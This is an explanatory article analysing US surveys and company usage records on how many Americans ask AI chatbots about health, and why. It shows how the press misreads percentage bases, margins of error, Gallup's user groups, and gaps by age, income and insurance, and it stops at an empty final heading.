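A correct percentage becomes false when a news story attaches it to the wrong base. This happened to Pew's February results. ABC News' *Americans are increasingly using AI bots* (2026) covered the survey on the day after its release, and ABC News wrote that 42% of "adults who used chatbots" used them to search for information and 20% for medical advice. Those are Pew's percentages of all adults. The shares of chatbot users are about twice as high:

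| Use | Share of chatbot users | Share of all adults | ABC's figure for chatbot users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching for information | 86% | 42% | 42% |
| Fun or entertainment | 51% | 25% | 25% |
| Medical advice | 42% | 20% | 20% |
| Diet and fitness information | 40% | 20% | 20% |

Pew prints both sets of results at the end of its report in a topline, which lists each question with its answers. The table for all adults shows that 20% use chatbots for medical advice, 28% use chatbots but not for medical advice, and 51% don't use chatbots at all, a group that only a table for all adults could include.

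A reader who took ABC's sentence literally would multiply 20% by the 49% who use chatbots and conclude that about 10% of adults, or 26 million people, get medical advice from them. The correct figure is twice that, about 53 million. ABC's list also included 38% for tasks at work, which is a share of only employed adults.

It would be just as easy to make the opposite mistake with Pew Research Center's June survey. Its topline shows that 50% of chatbot users use them to figure out what is causing symptoms, which is 25% of all adults. Reporting the 50% as "half of Americans" would double the real number.

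Arithmetic alone can sometimes show that a percentage was applied to the wrong group. West Health says that 14% of recent users, or about 14 million adults, did not see a provider they otherwise would have seen. But it also says that 66 million adults have used AI for health information, and 14% of 66 million is about 9 million. For 14% to equal 14 million, the group would have to contain about 100 million people, or 38% of adults.

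West Health doesn't explain the difference in its published text. The follow-up questions may have gone to a larger group than the 25%, or someone may have turned 14% into 14 million by mistake. If the group was larger, other estimates would change too, and the share of adults who asked AI about symptoms would be about 22% instead of 15%. Until West Health clarifies which group answered these questions, the 14% is safer to quote than the 14 million, but only as a share of recent users.

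Fierce Healthcare's ambiguous "64% of AI users" almost certainly refers to people who use chatbots for health information, not everyone who uses AI. About 70% of adults have used AI, according to Raynes and Maese, so if the phrase meant all of them, 45% of adults would be asking health questions every week. Rock Health found that only 32% use chatbots for health information at all.

News articles can also misuse percentages. Fierce Healthcare reported in a headline that chatbot use for health information rose 16%, but it rose from 16% to 32% of respondents, an increase of 16 percentage points, or 100%. Healthcare Purchasing News compares the 95% of adults who "trust" health care providers to the 36% "using" social media and the 22% "using" chatbots. Trust and use are different measures, so the comparison doesn't show whether people trust doctors more than chatbots.

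### Questions to ask of a new figure

A reader who comes across a new percentage can ask:

- **What was the exact question?** The pollster's topline or questionnaire is the best place to look, because news stories often change the wording.
- **Who makes up the 100%?** It could be all adults, chatbot users, or only people who have used AI for health. If the story also gives a number of people, divide it by about 264 million to see whether it matches a share of all adults.
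- **How much use was enough to count?** A person's first source, a regular habit and a single try are very different thresholds.
- **What period did the question cover?** A figure for the past 30 days should be lower than one for the past year.
- **Did "health" include diet, exercise or mental health?** If so, the figure isn't directly comparable with one for medical advice.
- **Could someone who had only read a search summary say yes?** A total above about 50% suggests that many did, or that the sample had too many AI users.
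- **Is the figure a total from a list?** If it is, look for the most common single use, which is easier to compare across surveys.
- **Was the panel probability-based or opt-in?** An opt-in result deserves more caution.

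## Telling real growth from differences between surveys

Gallup reported 16% in February 2026, West Health 25% in April and Yam 34% in August, but these figures are not evidence that the share of Americans who ask AI about their health grew. Gallup and West Health ran their surveys at the same time, in the autumn of 2025. Yam's survey came later, in June 2026, but it used a much broader measure than Gallup's, counting everyone who ever uses a chatbot for at least one of eight health reasons.

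To measure change, pollsters have to ask the same question of the same kind of sample at two dates. The question and the sample can be imperfect, because a constant error cancels out. If a panel has too many heavy internet users and its figure is four points too high in both 2024 and 2026, the difference between the two years is still right. But if the question or the panel changes, the error changes too, and nobody can separate that change from real growth.

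Comparing different surveys can also suggest a fall in use that never happened. Verasight's *Half of Americans didn't turn to large language models for health questions* reports that 51% of adults had not used a large language model, the technology behind chatbots, for health information in the year before June 2025, so about 49% had. KFF's *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026) reports a figure of 32% for the past year. Together, these results would suggest that use dropped by a third in eight months.

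Even two polls from one organization can mislead in this way. KFF's 32% comes from a poll that ended in early March 2026. In May, KFF asked how often people use AI for health information, and 59% chose an answer other than "never." The gap is most likely due to the May question offering "occasionally" as an answer.

### KFF's repeated question

KFF had also asked the May question in June 2024, which makes it the best evidence of growth. KFF publishes the full answers from both polls:

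| How often adults use AI for health information and advice | June 2024 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Every day | 6% | 7% |
| At least once a week | 7% | 13% |
| At least once a month | 4% | 9% |
| Occasionally | 19% | 31% |
| Never | 63% | 41% |

The first three rows add up to 17% in 2024 and 29% in 2026, the shares who use AI for health at least monthly.

Much of the growth was in occasional use. The share who never ask AI about health fell by 22 points and the share who ask occasionally rose by 12, while daily use hardly changed. Someone who consults a chatbot three times a year probably wouldn't call it a source they turn to, so a repeat of Gallup's question could well show a smaller rise than KFF's.

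The two samples were very similar. KFF drew most of its 2,428 respondents in 2024 and 2,480 in 2026 from address lists and the rest from prepaid cell phone numbers, and it weighted both samples on internet use. By 2026 it had raised the payment for taking part from $10 to $15 and added people's 2024 vote to the weighting, but neither change is likely to move a figure about chatbots by several points.

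A bigger concern is that people can come to understand the same question differently. KFF asks about "AI tools or chatbots," and search engines were still adding AI features in 2024. KFF warned then that its figures for general AI use might not count people who were using those features without knowing it. If more people now recognize a search summary as AI, some of them will no longer answer "never," even though their habits haven't changed.

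### Testing the 12-point rise

KFF gives a margin of error of 3 points for each poll. That is the margin for a result of 50%, so the first step is to reduce it for 17% and 29%:

June 2024: 3 × 2 × √(0.17 × 0.83) = 2.3 points

May 2026: 3 × 2 × √(0.29 × 0.71) = 2.7 points

The second step is to combine them into a margin for the difference:

√(2.3² + 2.7²) = 3.5 points

A difference larger than its margin is statistically significant, meaning that if nothing had changed, chance would produce a difference that large less than 5% of the time. KFF's 12-point rise is more than three times its margin, so chance is not a plausible explanation. The range for the rise is 8.5 to 15.5 points, or about 22 million to 41 million adults. KFF rounds its margins to whole points, so each survey's margin could be almost 3.5, but the margin for the difference would still be only about 4.

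A change between two surveys can be significant even when the ranges around their results overlap, so some readers use too strict a test when they take an overlap to mean that nothing changed. For example, two results near 50%, each with a margin of 3 points, have overlapping ranges when they are 5 points apart. But the margin for their difference is only 4.2 points, so the change is significant.

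A statistically significant difference between two surveys can come from a change in the question rather than from growth, because the test only rules out chance. A change in the question is the most likely reason for the gap between Gallup's 16% and West Health's 25%.

### Other repeated surveys

Rock Health's *The tortoise and the hare of care* reports a faster rise than KFF does. In December 2025, 32% of its respondents had ever used an AI chatbot for health information, up from 16% a year earlier. Over the same year, use of established digital channels, such as online search and health websites, grew by only 3 points. If the second sample had just included more heavy internet users, use of those channels should have risen sharply too.

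Rock Health's figures still warrant caution. All 8,000 respondents answered online and in English. Rock Health matched them to the census on gender, age, region, race and income, but not education, and it doesn't explain how it recruited them. It also invests in digital health companies, which benefit from signs of a growing market.

NORC measured the change from the 27% that Burke-Garcia reported from an October 2025 survey. NORC calls the change a year later a jump, but its summary gives no new total, only the groups that grew most: adults aged 45 and older and first-time users. The first survey had a margin of error of 4.1 percentage points, so if the second was the same size, its figure would have to be about 33% or higher for the rise to be statistically significant.

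Rock Health and NORC both count people who have used AI for health at least once. Someone who tried a chatbot in 2024 and then stopped still counts in 2026, so these totals can hardly fall. KFF's monthly figure would fall if people lost interest, so its rise is better evidence that people keep coming back.

Pew Research Center has measured chatbot use for any purpose three times, finding 33% of adults in August 2024, 49% in February 2026 and 51% in June 2026. But Pew changed its wording after the first survey, from "Have you ever used" a chatbot to "Do you ever use" one. A person who tried ChatGPT once and never went back would say yes to the first question and probably no to the second. The new wording should therefore lower the result, so real growth between the first two surveys was probably more than 16 points. ABC News wrote that 49% "have used" chatbots, up from 33%, which hides the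 change in wording.

The later rise from 49% to 51% could be chance, because the margin for that difference is 2.4 points.

KFF's and Pew's levels are hard to reconcile. In June 2024, 36% of KFF's respondents used AI for health at least occasionally, but two months later only 33% of Pew's had ever used a chatbot for anything. In 2026 the figures were 59% and 51%. KFF's broader term, "AI tools," may have included people who read search summaries. Both figures grew by more than half, so the trends agree much better than the levels do.

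The April report from Gallup and West Health is not a repeat of Gallup's 16% question. A repeat would offer the same list of sources to the same panel. If each survey had 1,000 respondents and a design effect of 2, the new figure would have to reach about 21% before Gallup could rule out chance.

### What company records add

AI companies have another kind of evidence, the messages people send to their chatbots. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reports that more than 5% of ChatGPT messages worldwide are about healthcare. ChatGPT has more than 800 million regular users, and one in four sends a message about healthcare each week. More than 40 million people do so each day.

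OpenAI's later figures suggest growth. *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (January 2026) put the number of people who ask ChatGPT about health and wellness at over 230 million a week. *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) put it at more than 300 million by July, a rise of about 30%.

That rise may only mean that ChatGPT had more users, since the July announcement doesn't give their total number. The definition may also have shifted. One in four of 800 million is 200 million, yet OpenAI published a figure of 230 million in the same month. Part of the gap may be rounding, but "health and wellness" is also broader than "healthcare." A change of definition that can add 30 million people could account for much of a 70 million rise.

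None of these totals is for the United States alone, and the press has sometimes missed that. Becker's Hospital Review's *40 million Americans use ChatGPT for healthcare* presented OpenAI's worldwide daily figure as an American one. Gallup's 16% happens to be about 42 million adults, but the two numbers don't confirm each other, because OpenAI's is a worldwide count for a single day and Gallup's is an estimate of American habits. eWeek's *OpenAI Makes ChatGPT Health Available to US Adults on Web and iOS* (2026) made a different mistake and reported 300 million questions a week instead of 300 million people. OpenAI had already put the number of healthcare messages in the billions.

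Usage records show what people typed, so they don't depend on anyone's memory. *How people use Copilot for Health* (Costa-Gomes, Tolmachev and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Microsoft researchers, analyzes more than 500,000 health conversations with the company's Copilot chatbot from January 2026. The researchers used a language model to sort the conversations into 12 main categories.

*Health Check*, by Tolmachev, Costa-Gomes and Sounderajah, reports that about 40% of questions sought general information about symptoms, conditions and treatments. In nearly one in five conversations, people described their own symptoms, wanted help with their own test results or were managing their own conditions. Surveys that ask about "information or advice" can't separate general questions from personal ones. The conversation records don't separate them perfectly either, because a person with chest pain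 may ask only what causes chest pain.

The Copilot records also show details that few people could report accurately in a survey. One in seven conversations about symptoms or managing a condition was on behalf of someone else. Questions about emotions and well-being rose from 3.4% of health questions during the day to 5.2% at night. People asked about symptoms and managing conditions at twice the rate on phones as on desktop computers. All of this comes from one month, so it can't show whether use is growing.

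OpenAI reports from its usage records that seven in ten health conversations take place outside clinic hours, which it defines as 8 a.m. to 5 p.m. But if clinics close at weekends, 123 of the 168 hours in a week, or 73%, fall outside clinic hours. To show that people use ChatGPT because clinics are closed, OpenAI would need to compare health conversations with ChatGPT conversations on other subjects, and it doesn't supply that comparison.

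OpenAI's rural figures are also hard to check. OpenAI reports more than 580,000 health messages a week from places over 30 minutes' drive from a hospital, but its table of the same messages by state, for "a sample month," adds up to about 555,000. The table may cover only some of the messages, but OpenAI doesn't explain the difference.

Usage records can't produce a figure like Gallup's because they leave out everyone who doesn't use the product. Each set of records also covers only one company, and adding them together counts many people twice. In a survey described in EMARKETER's *OpenAI's broader 'Health in ChatGPT' rollout tests consumer trust in AI*, 84% of people who use AI for health information used ChatGPT and 49% used Gemini, so at least 33% used both. The records also include people who aren't patients. Tolmachev and colleagues found health research and academic work three times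 as common on desktop computers, which probably reflects students, researchers and clinicians. They would have found more such use if the data had included work and school accounts, which Microsoft left out, according to *Chatbot health use reveals personal and practical needs*.

OpenAI and Microsoft both benefit from reporting large numbers. OpenAI released its January report in the same week as its health product and used the report to ask the Food and Drug Administration for clearer rules on consumer AI medical devices. OpenAI's figures of 230 million and 300 million come from product announcements. TechTarget noted that Microsoft announced Copilot Health soon after its own analysis. The counts may well be accurate, but the companies choose what to count and when to publish, and outsiders can't repeat the analysis.

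OpenAI's report also includes a survey finding that three in five US adults had used AI for their health or healthcare in the past three months. Axios' *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care* (2026) describes the respondents as ChatGPT users. If that is right, the 60% is a share of people who already use a chatbot, and the share of all adults would be much lower.

### Why openness can fall while use rises

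One repeated survey found declines instead. Ohio State Wexner Medical Center (2026) found that 42% of adults were open to AI as part of their own health care, down from 52% in 2024. The share who believe AI can make some health care processes more efficient fell from 64% to 55%. The 2026 poll had 1,007 respondents and a margin of error of 3.5 points. If the 2024 poll, with 1,006 respondents, had the same margin, the margin for each difference is about 5 points, so neither drop is likely to be due to chance.

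These results don't contradict KFF's, because KFF asked whether people use AI themselves, while Ohio State asked about AI in the care they receive. Ohio State Wexner Medical Center's *How providers are using AI in health care appointments* describes questions from the 2024 poll about AI that takes notes during an appointment or reduces waiting times. A patient can choose to ask ChatGPT about a rash and can ignore the answer, but has much less control over the software a hospital uses. In Pew's June 2026 survey, 63% of adults wanted more say over whether AI is used in their health care.

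The two groups may also be mostly different people. If 29% of adults use AI for health every month and 58% aren't open to AI in their care, the shares add up to 87%, so both results could be true even if nobody belonged to both groups.

Ravi Tripathi, Ohio State's chief health informatics officer, attributes the drop to the usual hype cycle, in which early enthusiasm gives way to a more realistic view, and expects openness to recover over the next two to five years. Disappointment may partly explain the drop, but on its own it should also have reduced use. It also fits poorly with KFF's findings on confidence. In 2024, 42% of adults were confident they could tell whether information from chatbots was true, and in 2026, 56% were confident they could do so with health information from AI. The questions differed slightly, so the size of the increase is uncertain.

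Ohio State's poll also found wide use of AI, reporting that 62% use it to help understand symptoms. That is more than twice the highest share of adults in any other survey that asked about this use, and it is almost certainly a share of only the people who already use AI for health. The same may be true of its finding that 51% had used AI to make an important health decision without consulting a medical professional, although Ohio State describes that figure as a share of all adults surveyed.

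## Working out who asks chatbots and why

For each of the four groups into which it sorted adults, Gallup gives a name, a share of the population and a short portrait:

| Group | Share of adults | Sources of medical information | Traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary Care Doctor Reliant | 30% | Their own doctor, and otherwise only other medical authorities | Older than the other groups; most likely to report a serious medical condition |
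| Low Engagement Medical Reliant | 11% | Walk-in clinics, emergency rooms, established medical websites or medical professionals they know, but no regular doctor | Younger and more male; lowest income; fewest college graduates; least likely to report serious health problems |
| Health Media Oriented | 29% | Doctors and established websites, plus books, podcasts, health news and social media | Most female; a bit more likely to be college educated than people who rely on medical authorities |
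| Health Self-Navigator | 25% | Doctors and established websites, plus friends and relatives without medical training, unofficial websites and AI | Younger; more likely to be college educated than people who rely on medical authorities |

The remaining 5% named no source.

The 25% in the last row is the share of adults who are Self-Navigators. It happens to equal West Health's figure for the share of adults who use AI. Chatbot use is common in this group, at 39%, which comes to about 10% of all adults (0.25 × 0.39). Self-Navigators therefore make up about six in ten of the AI users in Gallup's 16%, and the rest come from other groups.

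The two groups that rely on medical authorities use few other sources, so most of the other AI users are probably in the Health Media group. If all of them are, about a fifth of that group uses AI.

Similar arithmetic suggests that about 84% of the Health Media group has a regular doctor. Among all adults, the figure is 73%. The Doctor Reliant group, all of whom have a regular doctor, accounts for 30 percentage points of that total, and Self-Navigators, 74% of whom consult their own doctor, account for 18.5. Nobody in the Low Engagement group has a regular doctor, so the remaining 24.5 points must come from the Health Media group.

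### How to find groups in yes/no answers

Gallup says only that it used "a statistical analysis." The usual method for yes/no answers is latent class analysis, which assumes that the population consists of a few hidden classes, each with its own probability of naming each source. It also assumes that answers are independent within a class, so members who read health books are no more likely than other members to listen to health podcasts. Under these assumptions, if books and podcasts go together in the full sample, it is because some classes are more likely than others to use both.

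The model gives the probability of any set of answers:

P(y₁, …, y_J) = Σₖ πₖ Πⱼ pⱼₖ^(yⱼ) × (1 − pⱼₖ)^(1 − yⱼ)

J is the number of sources, and yⱼ is 1 if a person names source j and 0 if not. πₖ is the share of the population in class k, and pⱼₖ is the probability that a member of class k names source j. The formula multiplies the probabilities of a person's answers within each class, then adds these products, weighting each by its class's share of the population.

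Here is an invented example with three sources and two classes:

| | Class A (75% of adults) | Class B (25% of adults) |
|---|---|---|
| Names own doctor | 80% | 70% |
| Names friends without medical training | 10% | 60% |
| Names AI | 8% | 40% |

The share of adults who name all three sources has two parts:

Class A: 0.75 × 0.80 × 0.10 × 0.08 = 0.0048

Class B: 0.25 × 0.70 × 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.0420

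Together they make up 4.7% of adults. Someone who gives these answers has a 90% chance of being in Class B (0.0420 / 0.0468). By the same calculation, someone who names only a doctor has an 8% chance.

A person who names a doctor and AI but not friends has a 39% chance of being in Class B, so an analyst who assigns everyone to their more likely class would put this AI user in Class A. Across both classes, 16% of adults use AI. AI users in Class A make up 6% of all adults and those in Class B make up 10%, which is close to the split in Gallup's survey.

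A pollster has only the survey answers and must work backward from them. A computer program starts with guesses for the class sizes and probabilities, then calculates each respondent's chance of belonging to each class. It uses those chances to improve the guesses, and repeats both steps until the numbers barely change. The program can stop at a poor solution, so analysts run it from many starting points and keep the result that fits best.

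The analyst also has to choose the number of classes. An extra class never makes the fit worse, so fit alone would favor more and more of them. Most analysts use a score that penalizes complexity, such as the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

BIC = −2 ln L + m ln n

L is the likelihood, or how probable the observed answers are under the model, m is the number of quantities the program estimates, and n is the number of respondents. The analyst fits models with one class, two classes and so on, and prefers the one with the lowest score. Each extra class adds twelve quantities, which are its size and a probability for each of Gallup's eleven sources. With 1,000 respondents, a fifth class would add 12 × ln 1,000, or about 83, to the penalty, so it would lower the score only if it reduced −2 ln L by more than that. Analysts also judge whether the classes make sense and are large enough to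 be useful.

Gallup may have used a method other than latent class analysis, or added its own rules. In a latent class model, most probabilities fall between 0 and 100%. But Gallup's division between the Doctor Reliant and Low Engagement groups is absolute, which suggests that someone sorted those respondents by whether they had ticked the box for their own doctor.

### How real the groups are

Latent class analysis set to produce four classes will produce four, even if people differ only by degree. If some adults tick more boxes than others, the analysis can divide that continuous range into light, medium and heavy users, who then look like distinct types of people. Part of Gallup's result could have arisen this way, since two of its groups use few sources and two use many. The split between the Health Media group and the Self-Navigators is harder to explain this way, because both groups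 use many sources but favor different ones.

The four groups would be more convincing if they appeared again in a new sample, or if they still appeared after one source was removed from the list. It would also help to know how many respondents fit clearly into one group. Gallup reports none of this, but it does report that the groups differ in age, education and health, which presumably weren't used to form them. The most persuasive difference is that Doctor Reliant adults report the most serious illness, because a serious illness is a good reason to have a regular doctor.

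Pew's evidence fits less well. Gallup reports that Self-Navigators show little interest in health media, a category that includes social media. But Pasquini and colleagues found that 61% of people who get health information from chatbots at least sometimes also get it from social media, compared with 36% of all adults. Pew's threshold was lower than Gallup's, and young adults use both chatbots and social media heavily, so the results don't strictly contradict each other. They do suggest that the two groups aren't clearly separate.

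Gallup suggests that Self-Navigators choose sources that can give them personalized answers, but most people who use chatbots for health don't seem to rate them highly for that. In Pew's survey, 23% of these users said the information was extremely or very personalized, while 47% said it was not too or not at all personalized. They rated convenience higher, with 48% calling the information highly convenient. Half of frequent users found the information highly personalized, so Gallup's explanation may hold for them.

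### Age

Younger adults use AI for health more than older adults in every survey that breaks down the results. Pew's figures from 2026 are the most detailed. Yam gives the shares who use chatbots for any of eight health reasons, and Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* gives the shares for single uses:

| Age | Any of eight health reasons (June) | Medical advice (February) | Diet and fitness information (February) | Searching for information (February) |
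|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 44% | 27% | 30% | 54% |
| 30–49 | 40% | 25% | 25% | 53% |
| 50–64 | 32% | 17% | 14% | 37% |
| 65 and older | 17% | 11% | 7% | 20% |

Adults under 30 are about two and a half times as likely as those over 64 to ask a chatbot for medical advice, and the gap is just as large for using one to search for information. In every age group, the share who get medical advice is roughly half the share who search for information. Older people therefore seem less likely to ask for medical advice because fewer of them use chatbots at all, not because they are especially wary of asking medical questions.

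The use of AI for mental health varies more with age. KFF found that 28% of adults under 30 had used AI for their mental health or emotional well-being in the past year, compared with 18% of those aged 30 to 49 and 8% of those 50 and older.

Young adults have a high rate of use, but most people who use chatbots for health are 30 or older. In KFF (2026), which gives the results of the February–March poll, 20% of adults are under 30, 33% are 30 to 49, 24% are 50 to 64 and 22% are older. Multiplying these shares by Pew's rates for June puts about a quarter of users under 30, about 40% between 30 and 49, and a third at 50 or older.

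Some summaries mix up the measures. *AI is reshaping how some Americans get health information*, an article from the policy group Texas 2036, reports that 32% of all adults and 36% of younger adults have used AI for health information. KFF's 32% covers physical and mental health, but the 36% covers only physical health, so the gap between younger adults and everyone else is probably wider than those numbers imply.

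### Income and education

Yam reports that 48% of upper-income adults use chatbots for health, compared with 33% of middle-income and 28% of lower-income adults. Among college graduates, 44% do, compared with 23% of people with no more than a high school education. These gaps are far too large to be due to chance.

KFF's May 2026 poll shows almost no such pattern. According to the body of the report, about three in ten adults in every income and education group used AI for health at least monthly. But the report's summary says that AI use is more common among people with higher incomes or more education, which is consistent with those figures only if the differences are small.

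Part of the conflict with Pew could arise because Pew counted anyone who ever uses a chatbot for health, while KFF counted monthly users. If richer people are more likely to try chatbots but poorer users return more often, a monthly measure would show a smaller income gap. This can't be the whole explanation, because only 28% of lower-income adults in Pew's survey use chatbots for health at all, and nearly all of them would have to do so monthly to match KFF's figure.

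The difference in technology probably matters more. Pew asked its health questions only of chatbot users, so any income gap in chatbot use carried over into its health figures. KFF's broader wording may also include people who only read search summaries. Search engines are free and familiar to nearly everyone, so a measure that includes their summaries should vary less with income.

The two organizations also define income differently. KFF asks for total family income and usually reports three brackets, with the highest starting at $90,000. Pew adjusts income for household size and local prices. For a household of three, its lower tier ends at about $51,900 and its upper tier starts at about $155,600. Yam gives the example of the San Francisco area, where prices are 18.2% above the national average. A family of three there with an income of $59,100 is in Pew's lower tier but KFF's middle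 bracket. KFF's top bracket includes many families that Pew calls middle-income, which would hide some of the heavy use among the highest-income families.

Pew's breakdown is therefore the better guide to who uses chatbots for health questions, while KFF's is better for finding out who gets health information from AI of any kind.

### Race and attitudes to AI

In Pew's June survey, 56% of Asian adults used chatbots for health, compared with 39% of Hispanic, 35% of Black and 29% of White adults. The Asian figure covers only English speakers and might be lower if Pew had interviewed people in Asian languages. The six-point gap between Black and White adults is about the size of its margin of error, but the Hispanic and Asian figures are clearly higher than the White figure.

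KFF found no difference by race or ethnicity in the use of AI for physical health, but 21% of Black and 19% of Hispanic adults had used it for mental health, compared with 12% of White adults. KFF's write-up compares only these three groups, so it could not show the largest gap in Pew's survey. KFF also warns that race, age and insurance overlap, since Hispanic adults and younger adults are more likely to be uninsured. Some of the apparent difference between ethnic groups may be a difference in age.

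The use of chatbots for health varies even more with people's attitudes to AI than with their income. Of adults more excited than concerned about the growing use of AI, 60% use chatbots for health, compared with 21% of those more concerned than excited. Enthusiasm may lead people to try chatbots, but good experiences may also make them enthusiastic, and one survey can't separate the two effects.

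### Insurance

KFF found that 30% of uninsured adults had used AI for mental health in the past year, compared with 14% of insured adults. It found no difference between the two groups for physical health. Texas 2036 reports KFF's combined figures for mental and physical health as 40% of uninsured adults and 31% of insured adults.

These numbers are consistent if the extra users among the uninsured turn to AI almost entirely for mental health. Overall, 29% of adults had used AI for physical health. If that share was the same in both insurance groups, then 11% of uninsured adults used AI only for mental health (40 − 29), compared with 2% of insured adults (31 − 29).

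Age can't fully explain the mental health gap. Uninsured adults are younger on average, and younger adults use AI more for mental health. But even if every uninsured adult were under 30, the expected figure would be only 28%, and many are older. The cost of therapy could plausibly explain the rest of the gap, though KFF didn't test this. The poll included only about 180 uninsured people, so the 30% figure could be off by about 8 points in either direction.

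Pasquini and colleagues at Pew found that uninsured adults were modestly more likely than insured adults to get health information from chatbots, even after accounting for age, income and other factors. This is compatible with KFF's finding of no difference for physical health. Pew asked about health information in general, so its result may partly reflect mental health use. KFF also surveyed so few uninsured people that it would probably have missed a gap in physical health use of less than about 9 points.

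Chatbot use is higher among richer people and also among uninsured people, who tend to be poorer. Both can be true if lacking insurance raises use at every income level. For example, suppose 26% of insured and 36% of uninsured lower-income adults use chatbots for health, and a fifth of lower-income adults are uninsured. The average for lower-income adults is then 28%. If the figures for upper-income adults are 48% and 58%, and 4% of them are uninsured, their average is 48%. Both averages match Pew's, and in this example use is 10 points higher among the uninsured in each income group.

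### The reasons people give

West Health asked recent users whether they had used AI for each of twelve reasons in the past 30 days:

| Reason | Share of recent users |
|---|---|
| Wanted answers quickly | 71% |
| Wanted additional information | 71% |
| Was curious about what AI would say | 67% |
| Prefers to research before seeing a doctor | 59% |
| Prefers to research after seeing a doctor | 56% |
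| Wanted help outside normal business hours | 42% |
| Didn't want to pay for a doctor's visit | 27% |
| Didn't have time to make an appointment | 21% |
| Felt dismissed or ignored by a provider in the past | 21% |
| Was too embarrassed to talk to a person | 18% |
| Couldn't access a doctor or provider | 16% |
| Was unable to pay for a doctor's visit | 14% |

The shares add up to 483%, so the average recent user gave almost five reasons. A person who couldn't pay for a visit probably also wanted a quick answer, and the list doesn't show which reason mattered more. The shares for the two cost items can't safely be added together either, because some people may have given both. The share of recent users who gave at least one is between 27% and 41%.

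Among recent users, 69% of those under 30 cited research before a visit as a reason, compared with 43% of those 65 and older. The largest gap by income was in being unable to pay, a reason given by 32% of recent users in households earning less than $24,000 a year and 2% of those in households earning $180,000 or more.

Lack of time is a separate obstacle from lack of money, and it can affect people who have both insurance and a doctor. In *Why so many Americans are using AI for health guidance*, Swenson and Sanders (2026) interviewed Rakesia Wilson, an assistant principal in Alabama who sometimes works 70 hours a week. Wilson uses ChatGPT and Copilot to decide whether an ailment justifies taking time off for an appointment, and had also used AI to understand lab results after seeing an endocrinologist.

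KFF let people call each reason major or minor, which gives some idea of its weight. Two-thirds of users (65%) called quick information or support a major reason. Next came looking something up before deciding whether to see a provider (41%) and feeling more comfortable looking up health topics privately (36%). The Pittsburgh news outlet TribLive added the major and minor answers together for some of the reasons, and the totals look very different:

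| Reason | Major reason | Major or minor reason |
|---|---|---|
| Wanted quick information or support | 65% | 90% |
| Got test results before discussing them with a provider | 28% | 59% |
| Could not afford to see a provider | 19% | 46% |
| Had no regular provider or could not get an appointment | 18% | 45% |
| Felt the information was as reliable as a provider's | 18% | 65% |

A journalist could accurately report that either 19% or 46% of users turn to AI because of cost. The 19% is the better estimate of how many would have acted differently if they could have afforded a visit, because a minor reason is one that others outweighed. In summarizing the last row, Texas 2036 says that 65% of users felt AI was as reliable as a health care provider, but doesn't mention that most of them called this a minor reason.

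Younger users reported more trouble getting care. In KFF's poll, 38% of users under 30 said a major reason they turned to AI was that they didn't have a regular provider or couldn't get an appointment, compared with 6% of users 50 and older. Cost was a major reason for 29% of the younger group and 12% of the older one. Gallup doesn't describe its Low Engagement group as one where AI use is common, even though people in it tend to be young, poor and without a regular doctor. This is probably because someone without a doctor who relies on AI has an informal source, so Gallup would most likely class that person as a Self-Navigator. About a quarter of Self-Navigators, or 6% to 7% of all adults, don't consult a doctor of their own.

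Small changes in wording can also make a convenience look like a hardship. In Pew Research Center's June survey, 22% of all adults said they used chatbots to get health information "at little to no cost." Pew also reports this as 43% of chatbot users, and it works out to about 65% of people who use chatbots for health, more than four times West Health's 14% for being unable to pay for a visit. Wealthy people can also appreciate a free answer, so Pew's item measures an attraction of chatbots more than a lack of money.

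Figures for embarrassment vary in the same way. About half of Pew's chatbot health users said they sought information they were uncomfortable talking about, while 18% of West Health's recent users said they were too embarrassed to talk to a person. Presumably, many people would rather not discuss a topic but could if they had to.

### What people ask about

After nutrition and symptoms, the most common subjects in West Health's survey were medication side effects, at 46% of recent users, and help interpreting medical information, at 44%. Thirty-eight percent had researched a diagnosis or medical condition, and 24% had asked about mental health or emotional concerns.

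Many of these questions come up after someone has seen a doctor, such as those about a prescription's side effects or lab results. In Pew's June survey, 22% of adults used chatbots to learn more about a diagnosis from a provider, nearly as many as the 25% who used them to find the cause of symptoms. Tiffany Davis, a Texan whom Swenson and Sanders interviewed, asks ChatGPT about symptoms from weight-loss injections. The typical user seems to already receive care and have questions about it.

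KFF's questions about mental health show a wider range of uses than the phrase "information or advice" suggests. Eleven percent of adults had used AI to look up symptoms or general information about a mental health condition, and 11% had asked it for advice or coping skills. Ten percent had compared treatment options, 9% had talked through personal concerns as they might with a companion, and 7% had asked for help deciding whether to seek professional care. In all, 16% of adults had used AI for mental health, so more than half of these users had talked to it as they might to a companion.

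West Health's figure for mental health is much lower than KFF's. In its survey, 24% of recent users asked a chatbot about their mental health, which is about 6% of all adults if recent users are a quarter of the population. The gap may be partly because West Health asked about 30 days and KFF about a year, so KFF would also count people who used a chatbot during an earlier bad month and then stopped.

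### Cost and the poor

Among low-income people who already use AI for health, one in three cites cost. Most low-income adults don't use AI for health, so the share of all poor Americans who use it because a doctor is too expensive is smaller than one in three.

KFF found that 32% of people with household incomes under $40,000 who used AI for health called cost a major reason. KFF doesn't give the share of all adults in this bracket who had used AI for health in the past year, but 30% is a reasonable guess, since the overall figure was 32% and KFF's later poll found only small differences by income. Multiplying 0.30 by 0.32 gives a rough estimate that about 10% of low-income adults used AI for health with cost as a major reason.

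The reverse percentage is different again. Adults with incomes under $40,000 make up a third of KFF's sample, so low-income users who cite cost are about 3% of all adults (0.33 × 0.10). Users of any income who cite cost as a major reason are about 6% of all adults (0.32 × 0.19), or 16 million people. So only about half of the people who turn to AI largely because of cost have low incomes:

| Share | Estimate |
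|---|---|
| Low-income AI health users who cite cost as a major reason | 32% |
| All low-income adults who use AI for health and cite cost as a major reason | About 10% |
| Users citing cost as a major reason who have low incomes | About 50% |

The base also affects comparisons between rich and poor. In West Health's survey, 32% of the poorest users and 2% of the richest said they couldn't pay for a visit, a 16-fold difference. But richer adults are more likely to use chatbots for health. Pew puts the rates at 48% for upper-income adults and 28% for lower-income adults. Applying those rates to West Health's figures gives about 9% of all poorer adults and 1% of all richer ones, which is still a very large gap but closer to nine times. This is only an illustration, because the two surveys use different income brackets and questions.

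None of these percentages measures how many poor people can't afford a doctor. Someone who can't pay for a visit and has never used AI isn't counted in any of them. To find out how often people who can't afford a doctor use AI instead, a pollster would have to start with everyone who went without care because of cost and ask what they did.

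## Testing whether chatbots replace doctors

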